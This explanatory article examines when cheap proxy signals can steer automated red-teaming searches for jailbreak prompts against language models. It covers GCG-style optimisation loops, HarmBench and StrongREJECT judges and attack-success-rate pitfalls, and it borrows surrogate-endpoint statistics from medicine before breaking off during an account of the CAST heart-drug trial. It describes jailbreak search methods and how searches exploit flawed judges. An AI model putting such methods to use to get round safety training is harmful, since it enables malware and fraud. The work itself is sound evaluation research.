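# When cheap proxy signals can be trusted to guide automated red-teaming searches

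## How an automated red-teaming search uses a score

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. Red-teamers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, look for prompts (input texts) that lead the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as malware or help with a fraud. People can do this by hand, but there are too many ways to phrase a request for anyone to try them all. An automated red-teaming search uses a program that repeatedly generates prompts, sends them to the model under test (the target model), scores the results and keeps the best.

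The developer wants to measure judged harmfulness, meaning whether a person, or an automated judge checked against people, finds a response harmful under a stated criterion. A search may try hundreds of thousands of prompts, and judging every response carefully is expensive. Many programs therefore guide the search with a proxy signal, a cheap measurement used in place of the verdict. Examples include the absence of stock refusal phrases and the length of the response.

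### The loop

Most of these programs share one structure, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reduce to proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. With the beginning and end added, a run goes like this:

1. The program takes a harmful request from a list and proposes a batch of candidate prompts. It may alter a few tokens (the word pieces a model reads), mutate a template, or have another language model write variations.
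2. It sends each candidate to the target model and records the response, or sometimes only a number from inside the model.
3. It scores each result.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates and builds the next batch from them.
5. It repeats until a score passes some threshold or the budget runs out.
6. A judge looks at the final response, and the verdict goes into the reported results.

A program's search pressure is how hard it optimises its score, counted in steps, samples or candidates compared. It varies widely between methods. GCG, a method from 2023 that edits a string of about 20 tokens, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, as Nasr and colleagues note, so it scores 256,000 candidates for one string. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 13 methods against the same small open model and found that average token use ranged from under 900, for a method that reformats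 the request with a fixed template, to about 444,000, for the heaviest optimiser.

### Four jobs for a score

An automated red-teaming search can use a score to choose its next step, select the final candidate, decide when to stop, and report the result. Sometimes one measurement serves all four purposes, but a programmer can use a different one for each, and there are good reasons to do so. Papers often refer to "the" score or "the" judge as if there were only one.

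If the signal steering the search gives a low score to a prompt that was close to working, the program drops that prompt and everything it might have led to, and nobody sees the loss. A wrongly high score wastes queries, and the waste compounds because the program builds the next batch from the misjudged prompt. In one respect, steering requires less accuracy than the other three jobs. The signal can be a poor measure of harm in absolute terms and still be useful, as long as changes that raise the score also tend to increase harm.

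Errors in the score do more harm when the program uses it to select a response, because taking the maximum over many candidates favours those whose scores err upward. The program may submit a failure that scored higher than a real success. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses to each request, used a trained scorer to pick the most promising one, and had a separate classifier judge whether it succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and compared this method with using a single judge for both steps. The success rate was only modestly lower with a separate scorer and classifier. Part of any such gap comes from real successes that the scorer passes over, and part comes from failures that a single judge would pick and wrongly count as successes, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show which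 method measures success more accurately.

When a score is used to decide when to stop, false alarms do much more harm than missed successes, which only add some queries. A false alarm ends the search, so a request that might have produced a real failure of the target model a hundred steps later is recorded as unsolved or, worse, as solved by a harmless response. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the search. If a stopping signal fires wrongly on 5% of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance that it has fired at least once after 50 harmless responses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An error rate that looks acceptable on a fixed test set can therefore be too high for a long search.

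No later step corrects an error in the reported result, so it goes straight into the figure that a developer uses to compare two models or to decide that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand to make sure that none exploited weaknesses in the scoring. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used red-teaming benchmark, forbids methods from optimising directly against the classifier used for final scoring. It supplies a second classifier, built on a different base model, for checks during the search. This second classifier agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, against 93.2% for the final one. Separating them would give no protection if they made all the same errors, but they share only 26 on the human-labelled set.

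### What the cheap signals need, and what they save

The signals a tester can use depend on their access to the model. Someone working through a chat interface sees only text. Some programming interfaces also return output probabilities, which the model assigns to possible next tokens. Only someone with the model's weights can read its activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt.

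| Proxy signal | What the program needs | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Missing refusal phrases, output length | The response text | The judge |
| Likelihood of an agreeable opening | Output probabilities | The judge and most of the response |
| Activations | The model's internals | The judge, and often the response |
| A small classifier's score | The response text and a second model | The larger judge |

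The last column would matter even if judges became much cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues fix the length of responses at 512 tokens for their benchmark, so a program that waits for a judgeable response must generate up to 512 tokens per candidate before judging begins. A likelihood or an activation can come from a single pass through the model.

The price of judging varies widely. People are the most expensive option. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a $2,500 research budget for human labels to have five people rate each of 1,361 responses. Shorter and simpler texts cost less to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $416 for 5,000 social-media comments, and compares this with labels from the language model GPT-5.2, but the task was only roughly similar because the labellers were looking for hate speech. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026)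 compares a low-cost judge with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on general judging tasks and reports median waits of 0.15 and 1.89 seconds, respectively. Older statistical classifiers running on ordinary processors are the cheapest option. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) prices them for another task, detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training).

| Labeller | Material | Cost per 1,000 items |
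|---|---|---|
| Simple text classifier (*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*) | Jailbreak attempts | $0.00017 |
| Low-cost judge (*JEV-as-a-Judge*) | General judging tasks | $0.044 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a rubric (Souly and colleagues) | Responses to harmful requests | Under $0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | Hate-speech comments | About $1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (*JEV-as-a-Judge*) | General judging tasks | $12.18 |
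| One human label (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | Hate-speech comments | $83 |
| Five human ratings each (Souly and colleagues) | Responses to harmful requests | About $1,840 |

The costs span seven orders of magnitude, though smaller differences mean little because the materials being judged differ. At these rates, judging the 256,000 candidates from a single GCG run would cost about $11 with the low-cost judge, $3,100 with GPT-6 Astra and $470,000 with five human raters. Those figures cover one run, and a test suite contains hundreds of requests.

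Judges that use less compute are usually less accurate. Xu and colleagues compared Llama Guard, a fine-tuned safety classifier, with a judge made of several cooperating language models. Llama Guard ran 47 times faster and used an eighteenth of the tokens, but its F1 score was 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the multi-model judge. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) and recall (the share of truly harmful items that are flagged). The judge described in *JailMeter* (2026) makes at least five model calls per verdict, so its designers run it on a small model. Still, large-scale automated judging is no longer unusual. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) judged about 12 million responses with an open model of 27 billion parameters that scored 94.7% on their validation set. The case for using a proxy signal to save compute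 is weakest when the signal replaces only the judge and the program must still generate every response in full.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual output of all this is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, that an evaluator counts as successful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed, 66 report one. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified, a method produces N prompts x₁, …, x_N meant to elicit a behaviour y, the target model f returns a response to each, and a classifier c assigns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

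$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Two ASRs are comparable only if c means the same thing in both and the attacker gets the same number of tries before a failure is recorded. Published comparisons violate both conditions.

Take the number of tries first. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their sampling method and 0.31 for GCG on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues went back to the set-up and found that the 0.89 allowed 392 responses per request, with success if the selected best one passed, while the 0.31 allowed a single response after GCG had finished optimising. If one response succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

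$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.01 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of K = 392 independent attempts succeeds is 0.98. A target model that fails one time in a hundred can therefore have a measured attack success rate of 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing this rate with one based on a different number of attempts to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

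Their own experiments show that repetition can account for much of a headline figure. On 100 harmful requests, the single-try ASR stayed near 0.2 across nearly all the sampling settings they tried, while the best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings grew more random. They then gave the Llama 2 7B chat model 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Asking each request 50 times at a high randomness setting, with no jailbreak, produced an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model. That score came from a different judge, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a sophisticated method should beat plain repetition by a wider margin.

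Changing the definition of "success" can change the attack success rate (ASR) just as easily. Wan and colleagues saved 1,040 responses that GCG had drawn from two Llama models and ran eight common evaluators on the same texts. A model's ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Which model looked more vulnerable also depended on the evaluator. On one evaluator's five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes the annotator had found.

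The definition of success also interacts with the rules about tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the keyword test marks a request as successful if any one of several responses lacks the listed refusal phrases, so each extra response is another chance for a harmless response that doesn't refuse to count as a success. The paper proposes running all evaluators on the same saved responses. This ensures that any disagreements between evaluators are about the same responses, but it can't guarantee that a judge errs equally often on two different target models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models fail at the same true rate of 0.50 and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60.

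### The two usual judges

Research on this question often uses two automated judges with different criteria. Mazeika and colleagues made the HarmBench classifier by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on verdicts from GPT-4. It outputs "yes" if the response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour or a clear attempt at one, and "no" otherwise. Malware that would not run still counts, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure the target model's safety training separately from its competence.

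StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, puts competence back in. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that the program rescales to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

On StrongREJECT, a refusal and a willing but empty answer both score zero. A search that found prompts that made the target model cooperate but give useless answers could therefore raise its HarmBench success rate while barely changing its StrongREJECT score.

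StrongREJECT and HarmBench both stand in for human judgement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports accuracies of 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench on one recent set of human-labelled responses, so roughly one verdict in nine differs from the human one. The StrongREJECT rubric can run on any language model, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that the original accuracy checks do not carry over to a different model. Human labels are also limited, since the annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could judge whether code would work but could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

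A proxy signal thus replaces a judge that already stands in for people's assessments of a response. After 500 steps, a search will nearly always have a higher proxy score than it started with, because the program optimizes only that score. The increase alone does not show whether the search has also found more real unsafe behaviour.

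## How medicine decides whether a surrogate endpoint is valid

Clinical researchers also need to know when a quick measurement can replace a slow one. A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a control, then compares the groups on a chosen outcome, called the endpoint. The outcome patients care about, such as survival, may take years to observe, so many trials measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour shrinkage. Statisticians call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome it stands in for the true endpoint. Surrogates have sometimes misled doctors badly, as with a group of heart-rhythm drugs, and since the late 1980s statisticians have proposed formal tests for them.

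### The terms, and an example

The tests use three letters, which carry over to red-teaming as follows.

| Term | In a clinical trial | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the treatment | New drug (1) or control (0) | Changed prompt or attack method (1) or plain prompt (0) |
| S, the surrogate | Blood pressure, tumour shrinkage | The proxy signal |
| T, the true endpoint | Survival, heart attack | Judged harmfulness |
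| A case | One patient | One request and the response to it |
| A trial | One comparison of treatments in one group of patients | One pairing of an attack and a target model |

An invented example shows what the tests must detect. A tester sends 1,000 plain prompts to a target model and uses non-refusal as the proxy signal. The model refuses 900, and 60 of the other 100 responses are harmful. The tester then applies an attack to the same 1,000 prompts.

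| | Plain prompts | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 900 | 200 |
| Harmless non-refusals | 40 | 760 |
| Harmful non-refusals | 60 | 40 |
| Signal (non-refusal rate) | 10% | 80% |
| Harm rate | 6% | 4% |

The signal rises eightfold while harm falls by a third. An attack could cause this by getting the target model to agree to every request but answer vaguely. Yet the signal looks sound by ordinary standards, because harm occurs only when the model does not refuse, with or without the attack. A program guided by this signal would keep the attack and discard the plain prompts, even though the plain prompts elicited more harm.

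### Prentice's conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed the definition from which most later work starts. S is a surrogate for T if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. In symbols, where P(S | Z) is the distribution of S once the treatment is known:

$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \iff P(T \mid Z) = P(T)$$

Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid only for a particular set of treatments. His example is blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one in a trial comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a signal that works for one family of attacks can't be assumed to work for another.

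Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so researchers use four conditions that they can check within one. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set them out like this:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
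3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds nothing to the prediction: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth is the full-capture condition, and it does most of the work. When S and T are both yes-or-no measurements, a little algebra shows why. The overall rate of harm is the rate among non-refusals and the rate among refusals, each weighted by how common that kind of response is. If full capture holds, the treatment can change only the weights, so

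$$\text{effect on } T = \big[P(T{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(T{=}1 \mid S{=}0)\big] \times \text{effect on } S$$

With plain prompts, 60% of non-refusals are harmful and no refusals are. If those rates still held under the attack, 480 of the 800 non-refusals would be harmful, but only 40 are. The rate of harm among non-refusals is therefore 5% with the attack, compared with 60% without it, so the example fails the full-capture condition by a wide margin. It meets the other three conditions, because the attack changes both the signal and the harm rate, and non-refusal predicts harm.

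For a yes-or-no signal, P(T=1 | S=1) is the signal's precision. Full capture therefore requires both the precision and the rate of harm among unflagged responses to be the same with and without the attack. A precision measured on plain prompts, or on last year's attacks, can't establish this. In the example, judging just 30 non-refusals from each column would reveal the difference in precision, with about 18 harmful responses in one column and one or two in the other. The two-point fall in total harm is much harder to detect, because it is only about twice its standard error when the columns are treated as separate samples of 1,000.

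Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard it is to draw the line between S = 0 and S = 1 so that full capture holds. He considers using a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death from the disease. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying, but narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict. Non-refusal has the same difficulty, because it includes nearly all harmful responses but is so broad that an attack can produce many non-refusals that are harmless.

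#### Objections to the conditions

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, proved that the four conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition when S and T are yes-or-no measurements, but not in general. Their counterexample has a surrogate with three levels, at which the true event occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients, whichever treatment they receive, so full capture holds exactly. The treatment moves many patients from the middle level to the two ends, but the effects cancel, and 56% of patients have the event in each group. Many proxy signals are scores with far more than three levels, so they too can change without any change in the true outcome.

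*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that full capture alone guarantees that a treatment that affects T also affects S, but not the reverse. A red-teaming program relies on the reverse inference, from an effect on S to an effect on T, at every step.

Full capture is also hard to confirm statistically. Researchers test whether the treatment still affects T among cases with the same S, and they count finding no effect as evidence of full capture. But a small trial may miss a real effect. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the conditions can rule out a poor surrogate but never prove that one is good, and that capturing the entire effect is probably an unrealistic standard.

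### The proportion of the effect explained

If no surrogate captures everything, a natural next step is to measure how much it captures. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, proposed estimating the treatment's effect on T twice, once as it stands (β) and once while holding the surrogate constant (β_S). The proportion explained is

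$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If the effect disappears when S is held constant, PE is 1 and the surrogate accounts for all of it. If the effect doesn't change, PE is 0.

Freedman and his co-authors tried this on a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug, in which 3,806 men took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Coronary events occurred in 6.9% of the drug group and 8.8% of the placebo group. The estimated effect of the drug, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.261. It shrank to −0.131 when they compared men with similar cholesterol levels after a year, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%, so even a trial this large and long showed little more than that lower cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

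Freedman and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of the proportion of a treatment's effect explained by a surrogate requires the effect on the true endpoint to be at least four times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs objected that anyone who knows that effect so precisely no longer needs a surrogate. This objection has less force in red-teaming, because a tester can judge a few thousand responses once and then use the proxy signal on the millions that follow.

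The other objections carry over fully. The proportion explained exceeds 1 whenever holding S constant reverses the direction of the treatment's effect, so it is not really a proportion. It was 1.34 in two ovarian cancer trials that Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues analysed. The proportion also has no single value if the treatment's effect on T depends on the level of S. Freedman and colleagues advise testing for this dependence first and stopping if it is present. The 1,000 prompts would fail this test because the attack has no effect on harm among refusals but lowers it by 55 points among non-refusals.

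Buyse and Molenberghs also found that the measure combines two different quantities. One is the relative effect, RE = β/α, where α is the treatment's effect on S. The other is the adjusted association, which is how closely S and T go together among cases that received the same treatment. For continuous measurements on a standard scale, with ρ as the correlation between S and T within treatment groups,

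$$PE = \frac{\rho}{RE}$$

A PE of 0.5 could mean that S and T are loosely related (ρ = 0.5) and the treatment affects both equally (RE = 1), or that they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1) and the treatment affects T twice as much as S (RE = 2). A doctor would use these two surrogates very differently, so Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting ρ and RE separately.

In the example, the attack changes harm by −2 points and the signal by +70, so the relative effect is about −0.03. The negative sign is enough to rule out the signal for this attack. But using one trial's relative effect to predict the next trial means drawing a straight line through the origin and a single point. The estimate can also be very imprecise. In a trial of 190 patients with a degenerative eye disease, Buyse and Molenberghs estimated a relative effect of 0.94 for early loss of vision as a surrogate for later loss, with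 an interval from 0.20 to 3.15, even though patients in the same trial who lost vision early clearly tended to lose more of it later.

### Association between cases and between trials

The solution was to use many trials. In the 2000 paper, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues fitted a pair of equations to patient j in trial i:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}$$
$$T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

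Here μ is the average in the control group, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint in that trial, and the ε terms are what remains of each patient's result after the trial and the treatment have been accounted for. Two squared correlations then summarise the surrogate:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2 \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2$$

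(The second is the simpler of two versions in the paper. The fuller one also uses the control group's average surrogate value.)

The individual-level figure measures whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and the trial-level figure measures whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues accepted the time until the disease progresses as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer, where the figures were about 0.89 and 0.94. In the eye disease, the figures were 0.48 and 0.69, both too low.

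A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the final outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses women who receive drugs before breast cancer surgery. In some of them, the surgeon's sample contains no remaining cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. An analysis of 12 trials and 11,955 patients found that these women had less than half the risk of a later recurrence or similar event. But across the trials, a drug's effect on the rate of complete response barely predicted its effect on later events, with a trial-level R² of 0.03. In another form of breast cancer, disease-free survival after surgery was a much better surrogate for overall survival, with an individual-level correlation of 0.90 and a trial-level R² of 0.85.

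In red-teaming, the individual-level association is whether, among responses to one attack on one target model, those with higher signals are more often harmful. A program relies on this when it picks the most promising of several responses to the same prompt. The trial-level association is whether attacks that raise the signal more also raise harm more. A program that uses the signal to steer its search needs something close to this, because each change of prompt is a new treatment. A test on a fixed collection of labelled responses usually measures only the individual-level association, and the breast cancer trials show that this may reveal little about the trial-level one.

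Even the individual-level figure can change with the treatment. For the 1,000 prompts, the squared correlation between non-refusal and harm is 0.57 without the attack and 0.01 with it.

#### Limits of the trial-level figure

Squaring a correlation removes its sign. A signal that reliably fell as harm rose could have an R² of 0.9, so a tester also has to check the slope.

The method also needs many trials that differ from one another. In simulations by Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, the standard fitting procedure worked every time with 50 trials and large differences between them, but only 44% of the time with 10 trials and small differences. A red-teamer can produce trials far more easily than a hospital can. Running 10 attacks on 10 target models gives 100 pairings, but they are not independent, because each attack and each model appears in 10 of them.

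A high trial-level R² may not last. In advanced colorectal cancer, time to progression had an R² of 0.98 as a surrogate for survival across 10 early trials, when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer after the first treatment failed. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues explain that a drug with a new mechanism, or better treatments given afterwards, can break a relationship that held for older drugs. New attacks and newly trained target models could likewise break the relationship between a proxy signal and the outcome it is meant to predict.

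One way to test a trial-level relationship is to hide part of the data and try to predict it. In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) remove the effect on the true endpoint from one trial at a time, predict it from the surrogate and the remaining trials, and check whether the observed effect falls inside the predicted interval. Red-teamers could do this by leaving out one attack at a time, which would approximate the situation they face when a new attack appears.

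### The surrogate threshold effect

Some health agencies have set minimum values for R². But in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods and how regulators use them, Weir and Taylor (2022) doubt that one number can suit every context. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret: the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint.

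The equations for many trials lead to it directly. Write ᾱ and β̄ for the average effects on S and T across past trials, σ_α and σ_β for their standard deviations, and r for the correlation between them. For a new trial with effect α₀ on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the true endpoint is

$$\bar\beta + r\,\frac{\sigma_\beta}{\sigma_\alpha}(\alpha_0 - \bar\alpha)$$

and the real effect varies around this prediction with standard deviation

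$$\sigma_\beta\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The threshold is the value of α₀ at which the prediction is 1.96 of these standard deviations above zero.

Suppose that past attacks raised non-refusals by an average of 30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 20, and harm by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. If R² is 0.64, a new attack must raise non-refusals by 34 points before the tester can predict with the usual confidence that it raises harm at all. If R² is 0.25, the required increase is 58 points. If R² is 0.03, the figure for complete response in breast cancer, the required increase is 137 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. These calculations assume that the averages and correlations are known exactly, so the thresholds would be higher with real estimates from a few trials.

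The threshold effect, like R², assumes that the new trial resembles the old ones. Passing it also guarantees very little, since an attack that passes might raise harm by only a fraction of a point. The threshold can still rule out a signal, because if no achievable rise in the signal reaches it, no search result will be enough to show an increase in harm.

### Principal stratification

All these methods compare groups. Even in a randomised trial, patients with the same surrogate value may differ in kind between the groups, because the surrogate is measured after treatment. In the example, the 100 non-refusals come from prompts that got an answer without the attack, while most of the 800 come from prompts that needed it. The gap between 60% and 5% therefore reflects both the attack's effect on the content of responses and a change in which prompts get past refusal.

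Frangakis and Rubin addressed this in 2002 with a method called principal stratification, which Weir and Taylor describe. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and likewise T(0) and T(1). The method groups patients by the pair S(0), S(1). Since the pair doesn't depend on which treatment a patient actually gets, comparisons within a group are comparisons of like with like. S is a principal surrogate if the treatment makes no difference to T among patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged. For every value s,

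$$P\big(T(1) \mid S(0){=}S(1){=}s\big) = P\big(T(0) \mid S(0){=}S(1){=}s\big)$$

The main objection is that nobody can observe both results for the same patient. A patient takes either the drug or the placebo, and researchers must fill in the other result using assumptions they can't check. Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, reviewed 88 papers on the methodology and concluded that causal approaches like this one may be the most appropriate in theory, but that methods based on many trials were more practical because they are easier to compute and interpret. Newer versions of those methods replace the correlations with a measure of how much uncertainty about T the surrogate removes, so results can be interpreted the same way whether the data are yes-or-no, continuous or times to an event.

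The objection mostly doesn't apply to red-teaming, because a tester can send the same request to the same model with and without the attack, in separate conversations, and neither run affects the other. If the model's output is random, the tester can estimate the probability of each result by repeating the runs. The tester can therefore measure most of what a clinical researcher has to assume.

Suppose that the 100 prompts that got an answer in plain form also get one under the attack, so the attack has not changed the signal for them. They produced 60 harmful responses in plain form but can produce at most 40 under the attack, because the whole set produces only 40. A different mix of prompts cannot explain this drop, since the prompts are the same. The attack reduced harm where it left the signal unchanged, so non-refusal is not a principal surrogate here.

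### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The 1,000 prompts are an example if "better" means more useful to a red-teamer, because the attack raises non-refusal and non-refusal is associated with harm, but the attack lowers harm. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, the paper that named the paradox, shows that it can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal definitions, including principal surrogacy.

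The formula for yes-or-no measurements rules this out when full capture holds exactly and the link between S and T comes from the same trial. In practice, though, people usually learn the link from other data and then assume it holds under the new treatment. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways this assumption can fail.

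**The treatment has a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate.** A drug may lower blood pressure but also damage the liver. Similarly, an attack may reduce refusals but also make the target model's answers less coherent, for example by forcing an awkward format. If the damage to the answers outweighs the effect of fewer refusals, harm falls. This is the simplest explanation of the 1,000-prompt example.

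**The surrogate and the outcome have a common cause.** Patients who are healthier to begin with tend to do well on both, so the two are correlated even if changing the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. Response length could be a similar surrogate for harm. A target model may write longer answers on subjects it has more information about, and its harmful answers on those subjects may also be more useful. Length and harm would then rise together across requests. An attack that makes the model pad its answers would increase length without adding information. If the attack also had a side effect that lowered harm, the paradox would occur, with harm falling as length rose despite their positive correlation across requests.

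**The treatment changes the surrogate mostly in cases where the surrogate doesn't affect the outcome.** A test might include 900 mild requests, whose answers are never harmful, and 100 dangerous ones, whose answers always are. An attack raises the answer rate from 10% to 60% on the mild requests but lowers it from 40% to 30% on the dangerous ones, perhaps because its wording makes the model suspicious. Non-refusals rise from 130 to 570, while harmful responses fall from 40 to 30. This happens even though the quality of the answers is unchanged and, within each kind of request, more answers never mean less harm. The overall non-refusal rate rises because the mild requests outnumber the dangerous ones. A tester would see the problem by reporting the rate separately for each kind of request.

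A high trial-level R² doesn't rule out the paradox, because the risk also depends on the size of the effects. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give formulas for the probability that a new trial will show it. With the earlier figures for past attacks and an R² of 0.64, an attack that raises non-refusals by only 10 points has a 37% chance of lowering harm, while one that raises them by 34 points has about a 2.5% chance. Even a weakly correlated surrogate carries little risk if nearly every treatment being considered has a large beneficial effect on both measurements.

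### Where the analogy is weak

Death is an unusually clear endpoint, whereas verdicts on harmfulness contain mistakes. If one attack's responses fool the judge more easily than another's, the errors in T will depend on Z. A sound signal may then appear to fail full capture, or an unsound one may appear to pass because it makes the same mistakes as the judge.

Acting on a signal can also change the relationship a tester is trying to measure. Buyse and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a medical example in which doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to women who did not have a complete response. If the stronger treatment works, it helps the group with the worse surrogate results catch up, and the trial-level association may vanish even for a perfect surrogate. A red-teaming program uses its signal at every step to determine which responses are produced, so the responses left at the end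 are a poor sample for validating the signal.

The most important difference between a drug trial and an automated search is how the treatment is chosen. A drug company may have picked a compound partly for its effect on a marker, but the compound is fixed by the time the trial begins. An automated search tries thousands of treatments and keeps the ones that raise S most. It is as likely to keep a treatment that raises only S as one that raises both S and T.

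Suppose a program generates 1,000 changes to a prompt, of which 10 raise the signal by making the response more harmful, 90 raise it just as much in other ways, and 900 do nothing. The signal is informative, because 10% of the changes that raise it also raise harm, compared with none of the rest. But a program that keeps the highest-scoring change will pick one that doesn't raise harm nine times out of ten. If some of the other ways can raise the signal further than real harm can, a longer search will find them and make this mistake more often. Scores learned from labelled examples can have the same problem.

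Prentice's rule that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison is much harder to satisfy in automated red-teaming than in medicine. A tester who validates a signal on 20 known attacks has learned how it performs on attacks that people designed to produce harm. The search will produce prompts that nobody designed, selected for their effect on the signal. To show that the signal works for those prompts, the tester has to judge a sample of what the search finds at the search pressure they intend to use.

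## Surrogates that misled: heart-rhythm drugs and other trials

In the late 1980s, a trial of drugs that many heart patients were already taking showed that a surrogate can mislead doctors when nobody has tested it in this way.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some heart attack survivors die suddenly in the following months from an abnormal heart rhythm. The risk is higher for those with many extra heartbeats, called premature ventricular beats. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites earlier projects in which the frequency and severity of these beats predicted death regardless of how well the heart pumped. This seemed to imply that reducing the extra beats would prevent deaths.

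The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats very effectively. Their manufacturers estimated that by 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors were prescribing drugs of this type without verified evidence that they prevented sudden death. Beta blockers, another type of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats.

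The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first sponsored a pilot study of 500 patients, which checked that drugs could suppress the beats but was not designed to measure their effect on deaths. The full trial, known as CAST, began enrolling in 1987. The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes how patients entered it:

1. Each patient wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours. To qualify, a patient needed six or more extra beats an hour and a heart that pumped out no more than 55% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The limit was 40% for patients whose heart attack was 90 or more days in the past.
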